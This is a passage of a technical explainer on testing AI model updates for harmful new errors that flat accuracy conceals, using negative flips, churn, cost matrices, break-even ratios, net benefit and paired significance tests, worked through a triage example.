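# Testing model updates for costly errors that average scores hide

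## How an update can do more harm at the same accuracy

Companies often change the AI models they run by switching to a newer version, correcting a wrong fact, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware. An *update* here means any change that replaces a deployed model or its configuration. Before releasing an update, developers usually run the old and new versions on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers, and compare a single average score, such as accuracy, called the *headline metric*. Accuracy gives every wrong answer the same weight, so it can stay level or even rise when an update replaces minor mistakes with more harmful ones.

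Take a triage model that reads 10,000 cases and flags the urgent ones. In truth 500 are urgent.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases caught | 400 | 350 |
| Urgent cases missed | 100 | 150 |
| False alarms | 400 | 350 |
| Non-urgent cases correctly left alone | 9,100 | 9,150 |
| All errors | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

The new version misses 50 more urgent cases and raises 50 fewer false alarms, a shift that the bottom row doesn't show. Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. A statistical test can help judge whether the shift is more than chance.

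### What counts as an update

A change to any layer of an application built on a large language model can alter its answers. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists these layers as the underlying model, the prompts that carry its instructions, the settings that control text generation, the ordinary program code around the model, and the tools and filters that handle inputs and outputs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds the collection of documents that the model consults.

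Changes to the model itself spread to unrelated answers because a neural network uses many of the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to produce them. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on chosen examples, adjusts the weights until the model does well on those examples. Unless the developer adds a constraint, nothing in the procedure keeps other answers from changing. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests can start refusing harmless ones that resemble them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses a closely related problem by training a model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many previously correct answers it loses.

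A *knowledge edit* changes some of a model's weights to replace one fact, and *unlearning* changes them to remove a body of knowledge. Either can disrupt other answers that depend on the same weights. *Compression* usually stores the weights at lower precision, an untargeted change that can affect any behaviour.

A new version trained from scratch may behave differently from its predecessor on almost any input, even when it is trained the same way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) found the same in parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. Changing only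 the random seed of one parser turned a fully correct analysis into a faulty one for 3.67% of sentences.

Updates that don't change the weights affect behavior just as widely. A model reads its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, with every request, so a line added to stop one bad behavior is present in every conversation. Changing the search component of a question-answering system is another example. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method, with neural search models. Of 3,452 questions, BM25 returned a relevant passage in its top ten results for 1,600, and one replacement, E5, did so for 2,959. But E5 failed on 63 of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. Even a small change to one of BM25's settings caused failures on 20 or more of those 1,600 questions.

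### Why ordinary regression testing carries over poorly

Software engineers have dealt with harmful updates for decades. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) defines a *regression* as functionality that worked before a change and breaks after it. To catch regressions, engineers rerun their old tests after every change. Each test pairs an input with its expected output. A failed test means the change introduced a fault, which the team then repairs.

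This works for a conventional program because it normally gives the same output for the same input, and a correct program passes all its tests. A model can give different outputs for the same input, and even a good model fails some tests.

Models always make some mistakes, and an update nearly always changes which ones. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family sort comments into toxic and non-toxic, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Over these ten updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, at least one previously correct prediction failed 87.9% of the time. A team that followed the software rule of blocking a release on any failed test would rarely release anything. Newer systems show the same pattern. Irankhah and Arif (2026) found newly broken queries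 in every setting they tried, although each replacement improved the overall score.

Outputs also vary from run to run. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) tested a frontier model by having it find the themes in the same 100 pieces of customer feedback ten times. By the paper's main measure, 55% of themes had no match in another run, with no update in between. The figure ranged from 36% to 81%, depending on how closely two themes had to agree to count as the same.

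One way to separate real changes from chance is to ask both versions each question many times and count only the differences too large to be random. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) did this with 2,000 test items for a pair of Llama models and a pair of Qwen models. Most items showed no reliable change. In the Llama pair, performance got reliably worse on 10.3% of items and reliably better on 11.0%. In the Qwen pair, it got reliably worse on 12.7% and reliably better on 15.3%. Random variation therefore explains only some of the changes between versions.

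It is also hard to specify the expected output, because many questions put to a language model have no single correct wording. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) adds that requirements such as "helpful" or "harmless" are hard to turn into exact checks. Testers usually look for breaches such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of sensitive data, rather than differences in text. The result still depends on the prompt. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one update lowered accuracy by 9.6% when the prompt was a bare instruction and raised it by 5.1% when the prompt included two worked examples.

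Weighing regressions by the damage they do is one refinement from software testing that does carry over to model updates. Rerunning a whole test suite is expensive, so engineers often prioritize the tests, and researchers scored each ordering by how quickly it exposed faults. The existing metric applied only when every test cost the same to run and every fault was equally severe. *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization* (Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel, 2001) proposed an early alternative that lets both vary.

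### Backward compatibility

Machine-learning researchers came to study harmful new errors by considering the people and programs that depend on a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will need to return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

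Bansal and colleagues hired people to play a game in which an AI adviser helped them sort objects. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and ignoring the advice earned nothing. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better when the update introduced no new errors. When it introduced new errors, they did worse than players whose adviser had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Engineers call an update backward compatible if everything built on the old version still works with the new one. Bansal and colleagues adapted this idea into a score that measures the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

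Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, extended the idea from people to programs that depend on a model's output. In their example, a finance department checks receipts against a list of fake company names such as "Nlke" and relies on a separate model to read the characters. They retrained a character-reading model on a larger dataset with 25% label noise between look-alike characters. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the lower-case letter l fell from 77% to 17%, and they estimated that the chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. Accuracy on capital Z fell from 79% to 21%, although the noise had not affected its labels.

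### Flips, churn and slices

Yan and colleagues gave the elementary event its present name. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. Every test case falls into one of four cells. For the triage model they can hold these numbers:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | Still right: 9,000 to 9,450 | Negative flip: 50 to 500 |
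| **Old version wrong** | Positive flip: 50 to 500 | Still wrong: 0 to 450 |

The ranges are wide because error totals do not show which cases the errors fall on. The new version might miss 50 more urgent cases, raise 50 fewer false alarms and change nothing else. Or the two versions might have no mistakes in common, so that 500 cases flip in each direction. Accuracy is 95% either way. The change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips, divided by the number of cases. As Singh (2026) notes in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, it therefore reflects only what remains after opposite flips cancel. *Churn* is the share of all cases whose correctness changed in either direction, so it adds the two kinds of flip instead of subtracting them. For the triage model, churn is somewhere between 1% and 10%, and finding the exact figure requires comparing the two versions case by case.

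Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, had earlier used "churn" more broadly, for the share of cases on which the prediction changed at all. They pointed out that accuracy can rise from 90% to 91% while anywhere from 1% to 19% of predictions change. The two meanings are equivalent for yes-or-no outputs but not for open answers, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

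*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) reports 800 comparisons of a system's answers before and after its document collection changed. 46 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so correctness changed in 10% of comparisons while accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Another 155 went from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. These changes don't affect accuracy or the number of flips between right and wrong, but they can still do harm if the new wrong answer is more dangerous.

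Published negative flip rates use one of two denominators, and rates with different denominators are not directly comparable. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all test cases. Some later papers, including *RAGFlip* and Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), divide by the cases the old version got right. The choice makes little difference for the triage model, whose 50 negative flips are 0.50% of all cases and 0.53% of the old version's successes. The gap widens as the old version gets weaker. On a set of 648 financial questions, BM25 found the relevant passage for 306, and E5 missed it for 38 of those. These 38 flips are 12.4% of the old successes but 5.9% of all questions.

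A *slice* is a defined group of cases, such as one topic, user group or type of task, that evaluators score separately. The urgent cases in the triage example form a slice. Accuracy on them falls from 80% to 70%, while accuracy on the other 9,500 cases rises from 95.8% to 96.3%, and the larger group makes up most of the average. Ma and colleagues argued for using slices as the unit of regression testing because single cases flip too often to be informative and a whole benchmark is too coarse. In their set of 174 GitHub discussions, 90% of the negative flips fell on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. The new errors were therefore mostly missed toxicity, and seldom false accusations. Muse and colleagues build on the same rule that a regression test fails when performance on at least one slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's score.

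Detecting the harm then depends largely on choosing the right slices. Srivastava and colleagues corrupted the labels of comedy reviews in a training set of film reviews. At some levels of corruption, the retrained model improved on both positive and negative reviews but got worse on comedies.

Counting negative flips also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Sheng and Lu give examples from an update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. In one, the new version names the howler monkey instead of the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth. In another, it calculates a teacher's earnings as $2,925 instead of $7,425. Each counts as one negative flip, just as a newly missed urgent case counts the same as a new false alarm.

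## Putting a price on each type of error

A *cost matrix* puts a price on trades like the triage update's, 50 more missed cases for 50 fewer false alarms. It lists the cost of each possible output for each true state of affairs. Suppose a missed urgent case costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1:

| | Case is urgent | Case is not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags it** | 0 | 1 |
| **Model does not flag it** | 20 | 0 |

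The old version's errors then cost 100 × 20 + 400 × 1 = 2,400, and the new version's cost 150 × 20 + 350 × 1 = 3,350. The total rises by 950, or about 40%, while accuracy stays at 95%. Dividing by the 10,000 cases gives the *expected cost*, the average cost per case, which rises from 0.24 to 0.335.

The same calculation works for any number of outputs. In Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, the formula is

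expected cost = (1/N) × Σ (cost of cell × number of cases in cell)

where N is the number of test cases and the sum runs over every cell of the matrix. The outputs don't have to match the true states one for one. Ferrer's example is a system that reads brain scans. A patient either has a tumour or doesn't, but the system can recommend surgery, sending the patient home or further tests, and each choice has its own cost.

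The price of an error can also vary from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount. Two updates that each approve ten more fraudulent payments could therefore cost the bank very different sums.

### A common mistake in setting prices

Elkan warns that people often measure the entries of a cost matrix against different baselines. The German credit dataset, a standard collection of loan applicants, comes with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same money whether or not that person would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal.

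To show the effect of the faulty matrix, Elkan compares two groups of four applicants. The first contains one of each kind: a repaid loan, a default and two refusals, for a net loss of 4. In the second, all four people borrow and repay, for a gain of 4. The true difference is 8, but the faulty matrix gives costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

When two versions are tested on the same cases, this mistake adds the same amount to both totals, so the difference between them doesn't change. It does affect comparisons between totals from different test sets, and it distorts percentages. In the triage example, the rise of 950 depends on the price difference between right and wrong decisions, while the 40% figure also depends on counting correct decisions as free.

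### The threshold rule

Prices also determine when a model should flag a case. Let p be the probability that a case is urgent, M the price of a miss and F the price of a false alarm. Flagging the case costs (1 − p) × F on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the case isn't urgent. Leaving it costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

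If a missed harmful case is priced at 20 and a false alarm at 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the model should flag a case even if it is 95% likely to be harmless. With equal prices the threshold is 50%, which is the usual default in software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is probably not the best choice for a given task.

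The rule depends only on the *cost ratio*, M divided by F, so multiplying both prices by the same number changes no decisions, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out. The rule also requires the model's probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% turn out to be urgent.

### The prices hidden in other metrics

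Measuring accuracy is equivalent to measuring expected cost with every error costing 1. A triage model that flagged nobody would miss all 500 urgent cases but raise no false alarms, so it would also be 95% accurate. With the costs above, flagging nobody costs 10,000 and flagging everybody costs 9,500. Ferrer recommends dividing a system's expected cost by the lowest expected cost achievable without using the input. A score above 1 means the system does worse than ignoring its input. The old triage version scores 0.25 and the new one 0.35.

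Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, also weights errors implicitly, giving more weight to errors on classes that are rarer in the test set. With 500 urgent cases and 9,500 others, a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. With 2,000 urgent cases and 8,000 others, it would count only 4 times as much, even though a miss would do the patient the same harm.

The F1 score combines *recall*, the share of urgent cases that the model catches, with *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient is another popular summary. Ferrer compares three systems that each make 250 errors on 1,000 cases, half of them positive:

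| Errors | F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 250 false alarms, no misses | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 125 of each | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 250 misses, no false alarms | 0.67 | 0.58 |

When two systems make the same number of errors, F1 is higher for the one that flags more cases. The Matthews coefficient is higher for the one whose errors are more lopsided, whether towards misses or false alarms. Neither pattern is based on a judgement about harm. F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.58 on the triage data, but it would fall just as far in an application where false alarms were the worse error, so the drop is not a reliable warning of harm. Ferrer advises stating the preference openly, by giving misses more weight.

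*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing 32 measures. F1 was the only one that failed both of the review's criteria. Accuracy, F1 and similar measures are also improper at most of the thresholds doctors use, so a model with wrong probabilities can outscore one with correct probabilities. Researchers still rely on such measures. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

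### The break-even ratio

The main objection to expected cost is that people rarely know what each type of error costs. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend the measure but concede that developers often can't set the costs in advance. Their example is software that recognises a speaker's voice. The same software may be used to search for a speaker and to log people in to bank accounts, and failing to recognise the right person may be much worse in the search than in the login.

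Often a team can reach a decision without exact prices. With two types of error, an update changes the total cost by

M × (extra misses) + F × (extra false alarms).

If accuracy is flat, every extra miss comes with one fewer false alarm, and the change becomes (M − F) × (extra misses). This is positive whenever M is larger than F, so the *break-even ratio*, the cost ratio at which the two versions are equally good, is 1. A team that believes missing an urgent case is worse than raising a false alarm can therefore reject the triage update without having to defend the figure of 20.

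When accuracy changes, the break-even ratio is the number of false alarms removed divided by the number of misses added. Suppose a second candidate also misses 150 urgent cases but raises only 200 false alarms. Its accuracy is 96.5%. Compared with the old version, it removes 200 false alarms and adds 50 misses, so its break-even ratio is 200 / 50 = 4. The table gives the change in total cost from the old version, counting each false alarm as 1.

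| Price of a miss | First candidate (95% accurate) | Second candidate (96.5% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −150 |
| 2 | +50 | −100 |
| 4 | +150 | 0 |
| 5 | +200 | +50 |
| 20 | +950 | +800 |

The second candidate is more accurate than the old version but worse for anyone who thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 10 or 50 can still agree to reject the candidate. If their estimates range from 2 to 10, they need to agree on the ratio first. An update that reduces both types of error has no break-even ratio, because it is better at any ratio.

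With three or more levels of severity, flat accuracy no longer settles whether an update is worse. A simple check is to count the errors at or above each level. If no count has fallen and at least one has risen, the update is worse under any set of prices that rises with severity. If some counts rise and others fall, the answer depends on the prices. For example, an update might make 10 fewer severe errors, 30 more moderate ones and 20 fewer mild ones. If mild errors are priced at 1 and moderate ones at 5, the update is an improvement only if severe errors are priced above 13.

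### Curves for uncertain prices

A *cost curve* extends the table to every possible ratio. The horizontal axis is the false alarm's share of the two prices combined, F / (F + M), and the vertical axis is expected cost. A version whose decisions are fixed appears as a straight line. The lines for the old triage version and the first candidate cross at 0.5, where the prices are equal. The old version has the lower expected cost to the left of that point, where misses cost more than false alarms. Drummond and Holte, who devised the method, combined the cost ratio and the share of positive cases into a single axis. *Elaboration on Two Points* explains that this allows a fair comparison of classifiers when both the ratio and the share are unknown.

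Doctors more often use a related measure called *net benefit*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from a question that a doctor or patient may find easier than naming a price: how likely must the disease be before treatment is worthwhile? By the threshold rule, the answer reveals the cost ratio. Someone who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each case caught. If t is that threshold,

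net benefit = (cases caught / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t).

At the triage threshold of 1/21, the last factor is 1/20. The old version's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.002 = 0.038, and the new version's is 0.035 − 0.00175 = 0.03325. The loss is equivalent to catching 47.5 fewer urgent cases per 10,000 with no change in false alarms. A *decision curve* plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The method needs only the test data, not a separate study of patient outcomes.

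*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit and expected cost always choose the same model at a given threshold. They can disagree when averaged over several thresholds. Net benefit keeps the weight of a miss constant and varies the weight of a false alarm, while the type of cost curve studied in the paper keeps the sum of the two weights constant. Neither is right for every application. In prostate screening, for example, older patients have fewer years to gain from early detection and a higher risk of complications from a biopsy, so both weights change with age.

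Flores and colleagues propose averaging the expected cost only over the cost ratios that people consider plausible. They tested this on models that predict breast cancer, where guidelines put the threshold for preventive treatment anywhere from 1.66% to 3%, which corresponds to a cost ratio between about 59 and 32. One model, which they had tuned for a 2% threshold, had the worst Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. The Brier score is equivalent to an average over all possible thresholds, including many that no doctor would use. Within the plausible range, the tuned model did best, scoring 0.000545 against 0.000662 (lower is better), so a team that had selected on the Brier score would have rejected the best model for the job.

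### Correcting the mix of cases

Test sets often contain a larger share of urgent or harmful cases than real use, because testers want enough of them to measure. The remedy is to calculate the error rate within each class and then weight those rates by the shares expected in practice. Ferrer writes the formula as

expected cost = Σ (cost × share of the class × error rate within the class)

and notes that the share doesn't have to come from the test data.

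The old triage version misses 20% of urgent cases and raises false alarms on 4.2% of the others. The new version's rates are 30% and 3.7%. Suppose only 1% of real cases are urgent, instead of the 5% in the test set. Then 10,000 real cases would produce:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed | 20 | 30 |
| False alarms | 417 | 365 |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| Total cost at 20 to 1 | 817 | 965 |

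The cost now rises by 18% instead of 40%, the break-even ratio goes from 1 to about 5.2, and accuracy improves. If 20% of real cases were urgent, the break-even ratio would drop to about 0.2, and the update would be worse even if a false alarm cost four times as much as a miss. A break-even ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases used to calculate it.

The calculation assumes the model's error rates within each class are the same in real use as in the test. If real urgent cases are subtler than the test cases, reweighting won't correct for the difference.

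A model's probabilities need the same correction. Elkan proved a formula for it. In its simplest form, which uses odds, the formula multiplies the model's odds for a case by the new odds of the class and divides by the old ones. If the model rates a case at 20% when 5% of cases are urgent, the case's true probability is about 4.6% when only 1% are. That is just below the 4.8% threshold, so the correct decision changes from flagging the case to leaving it.

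### Net reclassification improvement

Medical researchers have faced the same problem when replacing one risk model with another. Doctors sort patients into categories such as low and high risk, and a new model moves some patients up and others down. In 2008 Pencina and colleagues proposed a score for these moves, the *net reclassification improvement*. As Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013) set out in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, it is the sum of two parts:

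- among patients who develop the disease, the share who move up minus the share who move down;
- among all other patients, the share who move down minus the share who move up.

With only two categories, moves in the right direction are positive flips and moves in the wrong direction are negative flips. Kerr and colleagues counted about 800 papers that used the index.

They mainly criticize the unweighted sum. They examined a study of 5,878 people, 209 of whom had a coronary event during follow-up. The new model added a measure of calcium in the arteries. With the high-risk threshold at 10% over five years, the index was 0.191 for people who had an event and −0.027 for those who did not, for a total of 0.164. The new model put 40 more of the 209 above the threshold, but also 156 more of the 5,669 who had no event. It therefore made 116 more errors overall, which the positive score hid. Because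 the index divides the first count by 209 and the second by 5,669, it gives one missed event the same weight as 27 false alarms, though nobody chose that ratio.

The extra errors don't prove that the new model is worse, though, because a plain count gives both types equal weight. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms per event caught. At that ratio, the 156 extra false alarms cancel the benefit of about 17 of the 40 extra events caught, leaving a net gain of about 23 events. The two models break even at 156 / 40, or 3.9, false alarms per event caught.

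Kerr and colleagues also found faults in other forms of the index. With three or more categories, a patient who falls from high to low risk counts the same as one who falls from high to medium. A version without categories counts every change in predicted risk, however small. In the heart study, predicted risk changed by no more than one percentage point for 53% of the patients without an event. This version can also be positive when the added measurement carries no information.

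Pencina and colleagues later proposed a weighted form, which assigns one value to each patient with the disease who moves to a higher category and another to each healthy patient who moves to a lower one. Kerr and colleagues proved that this is identical to the change in net benefit. Patients whom both models put in the same category contribute equally to both models' net benefit, so the change depends only on the patients who move, each weighted by the value assigned to that move.

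The same cancellation applies to any update. The change in total cost is the cost of the errors that negative flips introduced, minus the cost of the errors that positive flips removed, plus any difference in cost where one wrong answer replaced another. Kerr and colleagues recommend the change in net benefit for researchers who want a single number, but also advise reporting the results for the two groups of patients separately.

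### Harms with a fixed ceiling

Expected cost lets savings in one place pay for harm in another. That is reasonable for staff time and short delays. It is harder to defend for deaths, because the people who die don't receive the savings. Suppose 2 of the old triage version's 100 misses are fatal, and consider a third candidate:

| Error | Price | Old version | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal miss | 500 | 2 | 4 |
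| Other miss | 20 | 98 | 40 |
| False alarm | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| All errors | | 500 | 444 |
| Total cost | | 3,360 | 3,200 |

The candidate raises accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6% and lowers the total cost by 5%, but it doubles the number of fatal misses. The total cost falls because avoiding 58 ordinary misses subtracts 1,160, while the two extra fatal misses, at 500 each, add 1,000.

Raising the price of a death to 600 would block this candidate, but not one that avoided 61 ordinary misses instead of 58. At any finite price, an update that causes a grave harm can still pass by avoiding enough minor errors.

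The alternative is to set a ceiling on the most serious errors, such as no more than 2 fatal misses per 10,000 cases, and compare expected costs only among versions that meet it. However, a ceiling would also reject an update that prevented thousands of ordinary misses but caused one fatal miss too many, so it suits a short list of harms that the team has decided no saving can justify. Ferrer advises consulting experts in the task when setting prices, and setting ceilings requires the same expertise. A count as small as 2 or 4 also needs a statistical test before anyone acts on it.

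### Moved thresholds and lost ability

The triage update could have missed more of the urgent cases for two reasons. The new version may rank cases by urgency as well as the old one did but assign lower probabilities throughout, so that fewer cases cross the threshold. Lowering the threshold would then restore the old results. Or the new version may be worse at telling urgent cases from others, in which case lowering the threshold enough to catch the missed cases would raise more false alarms than the old version did.

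Ferrer describes a way to separate the two. Developers first measure the current version's expected cost, then measure it again after *recalibration*, a step that converts each score into a more accurate probability. The drop in cost is the *calibration loss*, which developers can remove easily. The remaining cost reflects the model's *discrimination*, its ability to tell the classes apart, which developers can improve only by changing the model itself.

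Suppose that after recalibration the new triage version catches 400 urgent cases again, but with 900 false alarms instead of the old version's 400. Its cost is then 100 × 20 + 900 = 2,900. Resetting the threshold recovers 450 of the original 950 rise in cost. The other 500 comes from the new version being worse at telling urgent cases from non-urgent ones, assuming the old version's threshold was already well set.

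Millard and colleagues suggest showing this on a decision curve by adding a second line for the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve at each threshold. In their simulated example, recalibration alone would substantially improve the model at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. A model can also be better than its rivals on one of the two qualities and worse on the other. In the breast cancer data of Flores and colleagues, one model was slightly worse than its rivals at telling patients apart, but it had a lower overall loss because its probabilities were much better calibrated.

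Developers should fit the recalibration on cases outside the test set. Ferrer warns that fitting it on the test cases can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, because the recalibration also fits chance patterns in those cases. This would make a loss of ability in the updated model look like a threshold problem.

The method also needs a score for each case. A language model that answers only "urgent" or "not urgent" doesn't provide one, but testers can approximate it by running each case many times and recording how often the model flags it. Without a score, they can measure how much the update costs at its current settings, but not how much of that cost a new threshold would avoid.

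## Showing that costly errors have not increased

The triage update raised the total cost of errors on 10,000 test cases by 950. Those are a sample of the cases the model will handle, and another sample would give a different figure. A statistical test estimates how much the figure could vary by chance. Whether the test detects a rise in costly errors depends on what the team measures, which cases it picks, and whether it must show that costly errors increased or that they did not.

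### Comparing the versions case by case

The old and new versions usually answer the same test questions, so their scores move together. For example, a test set with many hard cases lowers both scores. Treating the scores as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them.

The remedy is to score the change on each case: +1 if the new version gets it newly wrong, −1 if it gets it newly right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the loss in accuracy, and their variance is

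variance = churn − (loss in accuracy)².

Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing. The totals for the triage model left open which cases flipped. Suppose a case-by-case comparison finds the following:

| | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 80 newly missed | 30 newly caught |
| Other cases | 150 new false alarms | 200 false alarms removed |
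| All cases | 230 | 230 |

Churn is 460 / 10,000, or 4.6%. The standard error, which measures how much the accuracy difference would typically vary between test sets, is √(0.046 / 10,000), or 0.21 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 0.31 points.

When two versions are tested on the same cases, ignoring the pairing often overstates the uncertainty in their difference. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two versions that are each about 50% accurate and disagree on 10% of cases. Ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look 2.2 times as large as it is, so real losses can be mistaken for noise. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many test cases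 as the paired one.

Software can also lead users to test too few cases. In one of Kotawala's examples, the correct paired calculation requires 1,028 cases. Applying a textbook correction for pairing to the output of three of five common formulas and tools gives only 515, because the correction is meant for a different starting figure.

### McNemar's test

The standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers dates from 1947 and takes its name from the statistician Quinn McNemar. If b is the number of negative flips and c the number of positive flips, the test statistic is

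(b − c)² / (b + c).

When the two versions are equally accurate, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided form that tests only for losses. If the versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive, like the toss of a fair coin. The *p-value* is the probability that b + c tosses would produce at least b heads, and a small one is evidence that the new version is worse.

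The test was tried on several compressed or otherwise optimized models, using up to 25,282 benchmark questions. In one setting, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept some of its intermediate results at lower precision, and its accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. About 850 answers changed between correct and incorrect, with roughly 60 more becoming incorrect than becoming correct, and the p-value was 0.025.

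The evidence for the 0.3-point drop is weaker than it first looks. Kübler and colleagues raise the alarm if any one of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, so their rule could raise a false alarm up to 15% of the time. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% would require a cut-off of about 0.017 for each test, and the p-value for the 0.3-point drop is above that. The same change to an 8-billion-parameter model caused a 0.79-point drop with a p-value of 0.00002, which would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

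They also ran four changes that should not have affected the answers: repeating the same run, switching the software that serves the model, using one processor instead of eight, and moving to an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers still flipped. Computers round each intermediate result, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the final answer. The test flagged none of the four changes.

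Churn alone is therefore a poor warning sign. One compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter model flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. The second version lost accuracy because more of its answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

On the triage data, McNemar's test compares 230 negative flips with 230 positive ones and gives a statistic of zero, which is correct because accuracy hasn't changed. On the urgent cases alone, it compares 80 negative flips with 30 positive ones, giving a statistic of 50² / 110 = 22.7 and an exact one-sided p-value of about one in a million.

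### Testing the difference in cost

A separate test on urgent cases shows that misses have increased, but it leaves out the false alarms that the update removed. To weigh one against the other, replace the +1 and −1 with the prices from the cost matrix, 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm:

| Change | Cases | Change in cost per case | Total | Total of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly missed | 80 | +20 | +1,600 | 32,000 |
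| Newly caught | 30 | −20 | −600 | 12,000 |
| New false alarm | 150 | +1 | +150 | 150 |
| False alarm removed | 200 | −1 | −200 | 200 |
| No change | 9,540 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | | +950 | 44,350 |

The rest takes four steps:

1. The average change is 950 / 10,000 = 0.095 per case.
2. The variance is 44,350 / 10,000 − 0.095² = 4.426, so the standard deviation is about 2.10.
3. The standard error is 2.10 / √10,000 = 0.021.
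4. The 95% interval is 0.095 ± 1.96 × 0.021, or about 0.054 to 0.136.

The whole interval lies above zero, so the rise in cost is unlikely to be due to chance. Dugas and Gadoury (2008) derive the same average and variance for the cost difference between any two yes-or-no classifiers in *Pointwise Exact Bootstrap Distributions of Cost Curves*.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of 20. Repeating the four steps with other values shows that the interval stays above zero as long as a miss counts at least about 2.2 times as much as a false alarm. At ratios between 1, the update's break-even point, and about 2.2, the update looks worse, but chance could explain the difference.

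### Testing more of the costly cases

With 1,000 randomly chosen cases and the same error rates, the standard error grows to 2.10 / √1,000 = 0.067, and the interval becomes −0.035 to 0.225, which includes zero. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the urgent cases, because urgent flips account for 44,000 of the 44,350 in the last column of the table. Only 5% of cases are urgent, so a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them.

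The team can do much better by testing 500 urgent and 500 ordinary cases and then weighting each group by its real share. The variance of the weighted average is

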